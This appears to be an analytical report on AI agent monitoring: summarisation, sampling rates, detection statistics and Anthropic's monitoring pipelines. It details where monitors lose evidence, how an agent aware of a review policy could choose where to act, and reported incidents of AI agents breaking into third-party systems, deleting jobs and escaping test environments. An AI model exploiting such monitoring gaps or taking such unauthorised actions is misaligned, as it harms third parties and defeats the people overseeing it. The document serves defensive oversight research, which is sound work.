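Letting the monitor reason for longer usually raised recall, but Opus 4.6 didn't use the extra reasoning it was allowed, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it on subtle violations that followed a long harmless session. In Anthropic's figures, reasoning raised recall from 5% to 32% when there was padding on both sides of the violation, but recall was slightly lower with reasoning (63%, compared with 68%) when the padding came only before it. The version that reasoned also flagged more than three times as much ordinary traffic, so some of its gains may come from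 flagging more readily overall.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples, has so far produced narrow improvements. Martin and Roger trained an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, on 65,000-token transcripts with planted one-line violations. The model became much better at finding violations very similar to the planted ones but showed no statistically significant improvement on subtle ones. They also trained it on artificial business records with a policy about which transactions needed approval. This made the model slightly better at finding obvious violations and worse at finding subtle ones. Making the records more varied didn't help.

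### Reading selected segments

Another approach, extract-and-evaluate monitoring, uses two models. The extractor reads the whole transcript and picks out suspicious passages, and the evaluator judges the agent's behavior from only those passages and the task description. If the extractor selects the necessary evidence for 80% of violations and the evaluator flags 90% of those, recall is the product, 72%. A better evaluator could raise it to at most 80%.

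In one of the three environments in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, this method raised recall at a 1% false alarm rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next best view. Using a stronger model as the evaluator increased the gain to 31.5 points at modest extra cost, since the evaluator reads little text. The method did less well in another environment because the extractor often judged the harmful task harmless and left out the most incriminating passages.

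The extractor also has to read the entire transcript, so it faces the same difficulties that length causes. Splitting a session into blocks of 50 calls would shorten each reading, but calls 41 and 187 of the invented session would fall in different blocks, and neither block would contain a violation on its own. An extractor with the full text could select both calls, but opening a credentials file was allowed and might not look suspicious enough to select.

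Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, add hints to the transcript to help the models make such connections. Conventional programs link steps that use the same file and flag possible credentials and other security-sensitive content. A language model lists what the task permits, based on the user's request, and the programs compare each action with that list. In the invented session, call 187 might carry a hint that the task doesn't authorise the upload and that the archive contains a password.

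The researchers tested six inexpensive monitors on 1,037 harmful runs with all the agent's reasoning removed. They used 620 harmless runs to set the false alarm rate at 5%. Extract-and-evaluate with hints had the highest recall for five of the six monitors. The researchers also took 1,200 violations that the monitors had missed without hints and sorted them by the reason for the failure.

| What the monitor did without hints | Violations missed | Share caught with hints |
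|---|---|---|
| Didn't notice the harmful behaviour | 621 | 24% |
| Noticed only part of it | 34 | 21% |
| Described it but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 23% |
| Recognised it but gave too low a score | 272 | 32% |

In 45% of these failures, the monitor found the harmful behaviour but treated it as justified or scored it too low, so finding the right passage was not enough. Hints corrected about a quarter of the failures overall. The net improvement is smaller if the hints also caused monitors to miss violations they had previously caught.

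Rearranging a transcript can help a monitor even when nothing is removed. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, use a program to group an agent's steps by task and link each action to the request behind it and the response that followed. They tested eight recent models on 100 real coding sessions, using users' later feedback to determine which of the agent's decisions a monitor should have flagged. Grouping the steps raised the average score for identifying those decisions from 0.42 to 0.47 out of 1, and seven of the eight models improved. These were ordinary sessions in which a user might have wanted a say, so the result may not apply to agents that conceal what they do. The grouping gives the monitor no new evidence, so an ideal monitor would not need it.

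## Monitoring from summaries instead of full transcripts

Some violations only show up across hundreds of sessions, and no current monitor could read hundreds of full transcripts at once. Grouping a transcript's steps barely shortens it, so the usual solution is to have a language model summarise each transcript. The model then has to leave out details before anyone knows which ones will matter.

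### Summaries of summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the four-step method Anthropic uses to watch for misuse of agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

1. A language model summarises each interaction, which consists of one input and the agent's output. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary to a few hundred. The summary covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used.
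2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report lists the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model assigns the report to a harm tier, using written definitions and examples.
4. Human reviewers read the reports that this classification singles out. If a reviewer agrees that a report points to a violation, the reviewer opens the cited originals and a random sample of interactions.

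A user who asks an agent to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores one interaction at a time gets nearly the same evidence in both cases. Adding up a user's scores doesn't help much, because a score doesn't record what the agent clicked. Summaries do record this, so a model with 300 of them from one user could notice that the agent clicked on the same advertiser's banners every time and never reported a bug. Stolen accounts pose a similar problem. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time.

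Written summaries can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic told the summarising model to watch for harmful behaviour beyond its examples, and the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions didn't mention. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

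There is some outside evidence that summaries help. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that Anthropic's method raised the share of malicious computer tasks that monitors detected, with a larger gain for Claude 4 Sonnet than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That measure counts only malicious tasks, so a monitor that had become more likely to flag everything would also have improved. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that summarises each agent action and groups similar summaries, so that a person can look for unusual behaviour. Without the summaries, the first confirmed problem dropped from 3rd to 31st in the reviewer's queue on one test set, and from 1st to 3rd and 3rd to 8th on two others. This is probably because raw actions that involve the same tool or task resemble each other, whatever the agent was trying to do.

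### What 98% completeness leaves open

Anthropic staff checked a sample of summaries against the original interactions, which came from real use and from internal attempts at misuse. They rated each summary's accuracy (whether it was free of invented content) and completeness (whether it captured everything important) as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". Of the summaries by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96% scored "Mostly" or better on accuracy and 98% did so on completeness. Sumers and colleagues treat "Mostly", which allows minor deficiencies, as good enough for judging harm.

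Suppose 98% of the summaries were also complete at the company in the invented example, with its 10,000 sessions and 20 violations. The other 200 summaries would be incomplete, and all 20 violations could be among them. In general, if a share c of all summaries is complete and a share π of the sessions contains violations, then

share of violations with an incomplete summary ≤ (1 − c)/π.

With c at 98%, the limit is 4% if violations make up half the sample and 20% if they make up a tenth. If they make up 2% or less, the limit is at least 100%, so it rules nothing out. Anthropic's sample included test attacks, so it is more informative than a sample of ordinary use would be, but a single average doesn't show how the summaries of those attacks scored.

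Omissions may also be more common where they matter most. "Checked the project's configuration" is an accurate description of call 41 in the invented session, and a fairly complete one, because opening the credentials file was allowed. Leaving out the credentials file became a serious omission 146 calls later, when the agent uploaded the archive. A rater who compared the summary with the first 150 calls might reasonably have marked it "Mostly".

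Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the reports on whole users are harder to check. Reviewers opened the originals only after agreeing that a report pointed to a violation, so they could catch reports that exaggerated but not reports that left a violation out. Anthropic measured the recall of its harm classification against the resulting human judgments, so a violation omitted from the report would probably not have counted as a miss.

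### Filtering before human review

By April 2026, Anthropic was also using hierarchical summarization to review its own agents. A first-stage monitor saw the full context, and a second stage discarded 95% of its flags as common kinds of false alarm. The second stage then used summaries to bring about 30 transcripts a week to a researcher's attention. Researchers reviewed around 50 transcripts a week in total, including those flagged by the monitor that read only the latest output.

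Anthropic tested the second stage by inserting five transcripts into one day's traffic. The transcripts came from an internal exercise in which people had produced the harmful behaviour. The second stage surfaced four of the five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99%, so it might lose almost none of such violations or almost three quarters of them. It is still better than discarding 95% of flags at random, which would keep one violation in 20. If it keeps 80% of violations and no more than 5% of harmless flags, a surfaced flag has a likelihood ratio of at least 16. At the bottom of the interval, that minimum falls to about 6.

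The one loss may have happened at the first stage rather than the second. In separate tests, the first-stage monitor that answered immediately had flagged four of the same five transcripts, and its replacement had flagged all five. It is unclear from the published description which version fed the second stage. Anthropic didn't run a similar test on flags from the latest-output monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall, so the result applies to only one version of the pipeline.

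The pipeline can also lose evidence that a monitor has already found. In two real incidents, Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was then assessing, deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster by mistake. The first stage flagged both exchanges, but the second stage surfaced neither. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage concentrates on the behaviour most relevant to catastrophic risk, though the company would have liked to see these cases too. The second stage would probably discard the next accidental deletion for the same reason. The four-out-of-five result, which comes from deliberate attacks, is therefore weak evidence of how well the pipeline catches accidents. However, the pipeline did surface several of the model's most dangerous real actions, and some cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

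A later Anthropic method shortens the record even further. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes having Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. Claude records the kind of harm, if any, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates measure agreement with another monitor, so they don't account for harm that both missed. The method targets misuse by users. An agent's own violations are harder to detect this way because the agent would be reporting on itself and may not have noticed the violation, just as the agent in the invented session hadn't noticed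 that its archive contained a password.

### A short note on every step

A monitor that has to block actions can't wait for a summary of the whole session. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, which checks each action of a computer-use agent before it runs. After every step, a model compares the screen before and after and writes a short note on what the agent did and what changed. The notes average 41 tokens, compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot. The model writes them while the agent works, so they cause no delay.

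Before the agent acts, DeAction quickly checks the proposed action and approves it if it clearly serves the user's request. Otherwise, a slower analysis looks for malicious instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its outcome and judges whether it fits the task. If it doesn't, DeAction explains why and lets the agent try again.

The test set for DeAction contained 2,264 actions that people had labelled as aligned or misaligned. Misaligned actions follow somebody else's instructions, cause unauthorised harm or have nothing to do with the task. On a subset of these actions, DeAction did worst when the history contained only the agent's actions. Adding screenshots helped, but adding notes in short sentences instead helped more and cut the time per step from 18 seconds to 11.

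On the full set, the best version caught 76.8% of misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 7% of aligned actions. If 1% of actions were misaligned, instead of the test set's 44%, only about 10% of its alarms would be correct. DeAction also found that unintended harm, such as the invented password leak, was harder to detect than obedience to planted instructions.

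A note on each step would be more likely to mention the credentials file than a summary of 150 calls, because call 41 would get its own line and the model writing it would have only one event to describe. The notes don't seem to need a leading model. Ning and colleagues cut costs by 65% by using smaller models for the notes and the quick check, and detection stayed about the same, but a smaller model for the slower analysis did noticeably worse. *Hodoscope* also reports comparable results with a summarising model from 2024.

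### Compression without words

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, reject judging a session from its summary. Their system, Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression, uses two copies of a language model. The first, the compressor, reads the whole trajectory followed by 16 special tokens, and its internal state at those positions becomes a compressed record of the evidence. The second, the reader, receives both this record and the full trajectory and estimates the probability that the trajectory is unsafe. The compressor learns what to keep by training on examples labelled safe or unsafe.

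A result in the paper's appendix explains why the reader still needs the full text. Let τ be the trajectory, S the compressed record and Z the facts that determine whether there is a violation. Then

|P(violation | τ) − P(violation | S)| ≤ TV(P(Z | τ), P(Z | S)).

The error from judging by S alone is at most the total variation distance between the probabilities assigned to those facts given the full text and given the compressed record. The same reasoning applies to a written summary. In the invented session, the transcript makes it certain that the agent opened the credentials file. If a monitor that reads only the summary "checked the project's configuration" puts the chance of that at 5%, the distance is 0.95, and its estimate of the probability of a violation can be wrong by up to 95 percentage points. The researchers offer the bound as an explanation and don't measure the distance in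 practice.

Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with MAGE, a monitor that updates a fixed-size written memory as the session proceeds. On LongSafety, a test set of long conversations, MAGE's score fell from about 78% to 55% as the text grew to more than 8,000 words, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. They attribute the difference to MAGE having to select what to store before later events show what was important. Call 41 presents the same difficulty. Still, 8,000 words is short compared with coding transcripts of 500,000 tokens.

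In another of their experiments, removing the compressed record cut accuracy from 93.4% to 47.9% on one test set. This drop is less significant than it looks, because the reader's own weights are frozen apart from a final classification layer, so removing the record also removed most of what the system had learned. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model reached 92.4%. On a different test set, the system with the compressed record did substantially better, scoring 91.6% compared with 80.2% for fine-tuning.

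TRACE doesn't save any reading, because the reader still processes the full trajectory. The compressed record also consists of numbers that no person can interpret, so a reviewer can't check it for omissions the way Anthropic's staff checked written summaries.

### Planting violations to measure the loss

A company can measure directly how much its summaries lose. It plants known violations in real transcripts, summarises them exactly as it would in normal use, and counts how many a monitor can still recognise. The same monitor should also read the full transcripts, so that the company can separate violations lost in summarising from those the monitor would have missed anyway. Invented results for 100 planted violations might look like this:

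| | Recognised from the summary | Missed from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised from the full transcript | 62 | 24 |
| Missed from the full transcript | 8 | 6 |

Recall falls from 86% with full transcripts to 70% with summaries (95% confidence interval about 60% to 79%). With summaries, the monitor misses 24 violations it had caught in the full transcripts and catches 8 it had missed. The company should then read the 24 summaries. If most of them leave out a necessary fact, such as that the agent opened the credentials file, the summarising model needs better instructions. If the facts are there, the problem is in the monitor. The company also needs to test matching sessions without the violation, because a summary that makes every upload look suspicious would raise both recall and false alarms.

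Past incidents can be used to test a monitor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which gives a confidence interval of 40% to 100% for the detection rate. The uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests, because the four incidents are closer to one kind of case than to four independent ones. They all came from tests built by the same partner, with the same mistaken connection to the internet.

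A monitor's measured miss rate depends on which violations the evaluators plant. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) examines this effect for attacks. A company should therefore report results separately for each kind of violation, and include accidents such as the deleted jobs. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the summarising model, its instructions or the filters.

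### Links to the original text

Citations let a reviewer check a summary's claims quickly, but they can't expose an omission, because a missing event has no citation. Anthropic's reviewers also read a random sample of interactions, which can turn up something the report left out. But a small sample is unlikely to include any one event in a long session. A reviewer who opened 10 of the invented session's 200 calls at random would have a 5% chance of including call 41.

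An index made by a conventional program would be more reliable. It could list every file the agent opened and every outside address it contacted, with the call numbers, and the monitor would receive it with the summary. At call 187, the monitor could then check the index, see that the agent had opened a credentials file at call 41, and read that call in full. The program only has to recognise file names and addresses, not judge which events are important, but it would miss a password that reached the agent some other way.

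Links from a summary to the original transcript are useful only while the transcript exists and the agent can't alter it. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. If a company deletes transcripts after 30 days but keeps the summaries, a reviewer who becomes suspicious in the second month can no longer find out what "checked the project's configuration" meant in a summary.

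## Reading only a sample of the transcripts

Even a short summary takes computing power to write and time to check, so a company may put only a random share of its transcripts before a monitor. Say the monitor reads each transcript with probability s and has recall r. It then catches any given violation with probability s·r and misses it with probability 1 − s·r. If k transcripts each contain one violation, and the draws and the monitor's errors are all independent, the monitor misses every violation with probability (1 − s·r)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

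1 − (1 − s·r)ᵏ

The table gives this chance for a monitor with 90% recall. Anthropic used all four sampling rates in 2026 for different kinds of internal traffic.

| Share read | 1 violation | 10 violations | 100 violations | 1,000 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22.5% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 37% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 1.8% | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| 0.02% | 0.018% | 0.18% | 1.8% | 16.5% |

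At low sampling rates, a better monitor helps much less than a larger sample. With 1,000 violations and a 0.2% sample, perfect recall would raise the chance of catching at least one from 83.5% to 86.5%, while reading twice as many transcripts would raise it to 97%. Since only the product s·r matters, a crude monitor that reads everything can beat an excellent one that reads very little. A keyword filter with 10% recall on all transcripts would have a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten violations. But it would raise false alarms across all the traffic, and the 65% would not hold if all ten violations lacked the keywords.

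With ten violations and a 25% sample, the monitor catches 2.25 on average, and the rest stay undiscovered unless the company looks for them. Anthropic expects its staff to respond to a serious finding by searching for similar actions and reversing their effects, but as of April 2026 it had not evaluated how well such investigations work.

### Discovery sampling

Auditors looking for a rare but serious error, such as fraud, use a method called discovery sampling. They choose a sample large enough that it will probably contain at least one error if the total number of errors reaches a stated level. Finding even one error is reason to investigate fully.

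Auditors draw from a fixed set of records and don't read any record twice. If N sessions include k violations and a reviewer reads n sessions at random, the chance that the sample contains no violation is

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sessions from N. The numerator counts the samples that consist entirely of harmless sessions. For the 10,000 monthly sessions of the company in the invented example, a 95% chance of catching at least one violation requires the following samples.

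| Violations among the 10,000 sessions | Sessions to read with perfect recall | Sessions to read with 75% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | Not achievable |
| 2 | 7,764 | Not achievable |
| 20 | 1,390 | About 1,850 |
| 200 | 148 | About 200 |

Even if it reads every session, a monitor with 75% recall has at most a 75% chance of catching a single violation and a 94% chance of catching at least one of two, so it can't reach 95% in either case. The simpler formula, with s = n/N, gives nearly the same sample sizes, for example 1,392 sessions instead of 1,390. Finding no violations in a sample of 1,390 sessions is good evidence that there aren't 20 or more, but very weak evidence that there isn't a single one, because a sample of that size would miss a single violation 86% of the time.

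### What one draw contains

The effect of a sampling rate depends on what the monitor samples. Suppose it samples individual exchanges, each made up of a prompt and the model's output, and each exchange has a 25% chance of being picked. The chance of picking at least one exchange from a ten-exchange session is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, compared with 25% for a session with one exchange.

A monitor can sample a session and still miss the violation in it. If the monitor sees only the sampled output, its chance of seeing any particular violation is still 25%. If each prompt includes the session's full history, a later sample also shows the earlier exchanges. In a ten-exchange session, the chance of seeing a violation is then 94% if it occurs in the first exchange, 82% in the fifth and 25% in the last.

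In long sessions, earlier text is sometimes compacted, or replaced with a shorter version so that the agent can keep working. The transcript of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package has 1,881 actions, and Anthropic's timeline shows compactions at about actions 870 and 1,690. The model published the package at around action 1,400. If a monitor drew each action with a probability of 0.2%, it would have a 98% chance of drawing at least one action from this session, but only about a 44% chance of drawing one between the publication and the next compaction. After that compaction, how much the monitor could learn about the publication from a draw would depend on what the shortened text included.

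Some violations are spread over several sessions. If an agent reads credentials in one session and passes them to a second session that uploads them, a monitor that draws 5% of sessions independently has a 0.25% chance of reading both. Drawing 5% of users and reading all their sessions would raise that to 5%, provided both sessions belong to the same user. But the sample then covers fewer users, and a few very active ones can dominate it.

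### Anthropic's sampling rates

In April 2026, Anthropic published the rates for its two offline monitors, which covered most of its staff's use of its models.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Latest output | All |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Latest output | 5% |
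| Exchanges in which an agent takes an action, from the most common agent software | Everything so far | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Everything so far | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Everything so far | A further 0.02% |
| Anything the latest-output monitor flags | Everything so far | All |

Anthropic said the 25% rate was enough for the full-context monitor to read the majority of prompts from the common agent software, because most sessions contain many actions. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same rates and reports that roughly half of that software's text reaches the full-context monitor. In April, the monitors did not cover reinforcement learning, which had its own monitoring, or most evaluations. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, but gave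 no sampling rates for the added traffic.

GovAI asks companies to report coverage separately for each type of deployment, because a single average can hide a large gap. If 90% of a company's agent actions came from software with a 25% sampling rate and 10% from software with a 0.2% rate, average coverage would be about 22.5%, but a violation in the second group would almost certainly go unread.

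According to the security blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all took place in traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April statement that most evaluations fell outside the monitoring, and the main reason for the higher rating was an exercise that AISI ran, not Anthropic. If the blog is right, and the monitor sampled whole runs at that rate and had 90% recall on those it read, it had a 1.8% chance of catching at least one of the ten runs in which agents took unsanctioned actions. The chance would be higher for long runs if the monitor sampled individual exchanges instead.

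### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

A simple random sample gives every session the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the company divides the sessions into groups and draws a set number from each. If it draws more heavily from the groups that look dangerous, the sample is also risk-weighted.

Suppose that 500 of the company's 10,000 sessions contain a recorded credentials access or upload, and reviewers can read 1,000 sessions and recognise every violation they read. The best way to choose the 1,000 depends on where the 20 violations are. Most of them are probably among the 500, but if a logging fault removed the relevant entries, they could be among the other 9,500.

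| Sessions read | Chance of catching at least one if 16 of the 20 are among the 500 | Chance if none are among the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 88% | 88% |
| All 500, plus 500 of the other 9,500 | 100% | 66% |
| Only the 500 | 100% | 0% |

In the more likely case, the risk-weighted sample catches 16.2 violations on average, compared with 2 for the random sample. In the other case it does worse, but it still has a good chance of showing the company that its idea of a risky session is wrong, which reviewers who read only the 500 would never find out.

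A risk-weighted sample gives a misleading picture of the overall violation rate unless the company corrects for the unequal chances of selection. Finding 16 violations in 1,000 sessions would suggest 160 in all 10,000, which is eight times too many. The correction is to count each violation found as 1/π, where π was the chance that reviewers would read that session:

estimated number of violations = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the violations found

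The Horvitz–Thompson estimator counts each violation found as 1/πᵢ, where πᵢ is its chance of being selected. A violation therefore adds 1/πᵢ to the estimate with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, which averages to exactly 1. In the example, each violation found among the 500 counts once, and each one found among the other 9,500 counts 19 times. The estimate averages 16 + (4/19) × 19 = 20, the true number. A single month's estimate can still be far off. It would be 16 if reviewers found none of the four violations among the 9,500 and 35 if they found one. The estimate's standard deviation is about 8.5, compared with 13.4 for the random sample.

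With Anthropic's rates, a violation found only through the 25% sample would count as 4 violations, one from the 0.2% sample as 500, and one from the 0.02% sample as 5,000. These weights apply to exchanges, so estimating the number of violating sessions would also require correcting for session length. Estimates from the 0.02% sample are nearly useless for rare violations. If there were 1,000 violations and recall were 90%, that sample would catch none of them 83.5% of the time, and the estimate would be zero.

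The correction works only if every session has a known chance of selection above zero. Transcripts that a monitor selects because they look suspicious are useful for finding violations, but they can't show how many the monitor misses. Reviewers need transcripts chosen without regard to the monitor's scores to estimate that number. To check the models it uses to score training runs and some automated tests, Anthropic had researchers spend tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of these at random or by other methods independent of the scores, and found few important misses.

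### When behaviour responds to sampling

All these calculations assume that how the company samples transcripts doesn't affect where violations occur. Game theorists drop this assumption when they study inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may adapt to the inspections.

Imagine that a company can review sessions on its production systems or on its test servers each night, but not both. An unstopped violation does 3 units of harm on the production systems and 1 unit on the test servers. An agent that intends to commit one violation knows the company's policy and picks the place where it expects to do more harm. If the company always reviews production, the agent acts on the test servers and does 1 unit of harm. If the company tosses a coin to decide which to review, the agent acts on production, where the expected harm is 1.5 units.

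The company can do better by reviewing production with probability x. The expected harm is then 3(1 − x) on production and x on the test servers. When x = 3/4, the agent can expect to do only 0.75 units of harm wherever it acts. With any other x, it could expect to do more harm than that in one of the two places. The best policy is therefore random but not uniform, and it works even if the agent knows the probabilities, as long as it can't predict each night's choice. A fixed rule, such as reviewing every 500th session, doesn't protect against an agent that knows the rule.

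Sampling may also deter violations. An agent that gains G from an undetected violation and loses L if the monitor catches it does better by complying when the detection probability is above G/(G + L). If L is nine times G, this threshold is 10%, which a monitor with 90% recall reaches by reading about 11% of sessions. If it read only 0.2% of sessions, L would have to be about 555 times G. It is unclear whether current AI agents weigh risks this way. In Ghosh's tests, telling a model that its session was recorded reduced cheating, but a plain instruction not to cheat reduced it more. Deterrence wouldn't prevent an accident like the invented password leak.

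Anthropic treats the gaps in its coverage as similar to a fixed reduction in recall, which is also the assumption behind multiplying s by r. It acknowledges that a sufficiently well-informed model could predict some of the gaps, but it considered Mythos Preview unlikely to exploit them competently, partly because its models didn't mention them when asked to guess the monitoring system's main weaknesses. Anthropic also says its protections depend significantly on secrecy. Keeping secret which traffic goes unread stops working once the information leaks, but selecting traffic to read at random would still work if the rate were high enough.

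### Never, or at least twice

Repeated violations are easier to catch, and Anthropic's case for its monitoring relies partly on repetition. In April, it argued that if Mythos Preview attacked at all, meaning that it pursued one of the harmful plans in the company's risk assessment, it would probably do so more than once. The supporting calculation supposes that a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This is highest when p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the model attacks either never or at least twice is therefore no lower than

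1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

This is about 56% for three opportunities and approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as the number of opportunities grows. The formula printed in Anthropic's footnote lacks the leading "1 −", but the percentages beside it are correct.

The calculation is not enough to support Anthropic's argument, because more than half of the 63% is the probability that the model never attacks. When the model has many opportunities to attack, the probabilities depend on the average number of attacks, np.

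| Average number of attacks | Never | Exactly once | At least twice | At least twice, given at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A model that averages one attack is more likely to attack exactly once than several times. Several attacks become more likely than one only when the average exceeds about 1.26. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to hit the exact value of p that maximises the chance of a single attack. That is true, but if p is lower, the model usually doesn't attack at all, and when it does, it nearly always attacks just once.

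Two attacks may also go undetected. If a monitor with 90% recall reads 25% of transcripts, it has a 40% chance of catching at least one of them. The chance that the model attacks and the monitor catches nothing is highest, at 50%, when the model makes about 1.9 attacks on average. If the monitor read every transcript, the highest chance would be about 4%.

A further assumption is that attacks are independent of one another. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that change a model's weights or instructions in a way that discourages later attacks. In the real incidents from its cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four runs of a single test, while each of the other three incidents consisted of one run. The four runs probably resembled each other because the situation was the same each time. When violations repeat in this way, they all fall in one type of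 traffic, where the monitor may read 25% of exchanges or none. Each run also contained many harmful actions, so the number of "attacks" depends on whether one counts runs or actions.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, gives a different reason to doubt the argument. Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour, so evidence of a serious attempt might not stand out from it. Even a violation that the monitor flagged might then not lead to action.

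### A search with an incomplete list

The analysis so far assumes that the company knows which transcripts it could read. In its July 2026 search, Anthropic reviewed all 141,006 runs on its list of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search still missed an incident, which could not have been due to sampling error.

Anthropic began the search two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and by the next day had identified the three incidents, which involved six runs. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

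Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for the incidents because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, the independent organisation investigating the incidents. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model gained administrator-level access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

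Statisticians draw a sample from a list called the sampling frame. A transcript outside the frame cannot be selected, so its s is zero, and neither a larger sample nor a better monitor can find a violation in it. Weighting cannot correct for the omission either, because the weight 1/π is undefined when π is zero. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic about the frame. The office asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

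Anthropic responded to its discovery by widening the frame to the 481 million transcripts of its later two-stage search. These included every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as training environments, the logs of helper agents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic could do this because it kept records of far more activity than it routinely monitored. Apart from the four known incidents, the search found none of similar or greater severity. The original list had therefore included six of the seven runs now known to be involved, or 86%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is 42% to over 99%, and even that assumes the four similar Opus 4.7 runs are independent.

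A random 0.2% sample of the 481 million transcripts would have contained about 960,000 of them, but would have had only a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven runs. Anthropic's first-stage filter covered the whole set, but the list of transcripts it selected could also be incomplete. If the filter had wrongly rejected four harmful transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 249 million of the rejected ones at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting known cases of internet access among the transcripts would test the filter with less work.

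Even the wider frame could include only recorded activity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. One of the agents working on that employee's task deleted a large number of computing jobs, and the company learned of the agents only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no transcript to confirm this.

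## Bounding the true failure rate with an imperfect checker

When a company finds no violations in a sample, it can use statistical model checking to calculate how high the violation rate could still be. Engineers run a system many times, or collect recordings of past runs, check each run against a rule, and use the number of violations to bound the probability that a run breaks the rule. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that this requires only the ability to run the system, not a description of how it works inside. That suits language-model agents, but few researchers have tried it on them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safety rules, includes only one study that treats safety as a probability, the ProbGuard study.

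### How many runs

Suppose that n independent runs each break the rule with probability p, and that p̂ is the share that do. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is wrong by e or more to 2exp(−2ne²). Setting this chance equal to d and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

*Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) uses a bound of this type to calculate the number of runs, n, after the user chooses the allowed error, e, and the chance of exceeding it, d. For an error of 1 percentage point and a 5% chance of exceeding it, n is 18,445, however complicated the system is.

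An error of 1 percentage point is too large to be useful to the company in the invented example, where 0.2% of sessions contain a violation. Reducing the error to 0.1 points takes 1.8 million runs, and runs of language-model agents are slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) checked a simulation with and without a language model controlling one of its agents. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it. Twenty were enough because the outcome hardly varied and the researchers accepted a wide margin of error. At the same speed, the 18,445 runs needed for an error of 1 point would take about 95 days on one machine.

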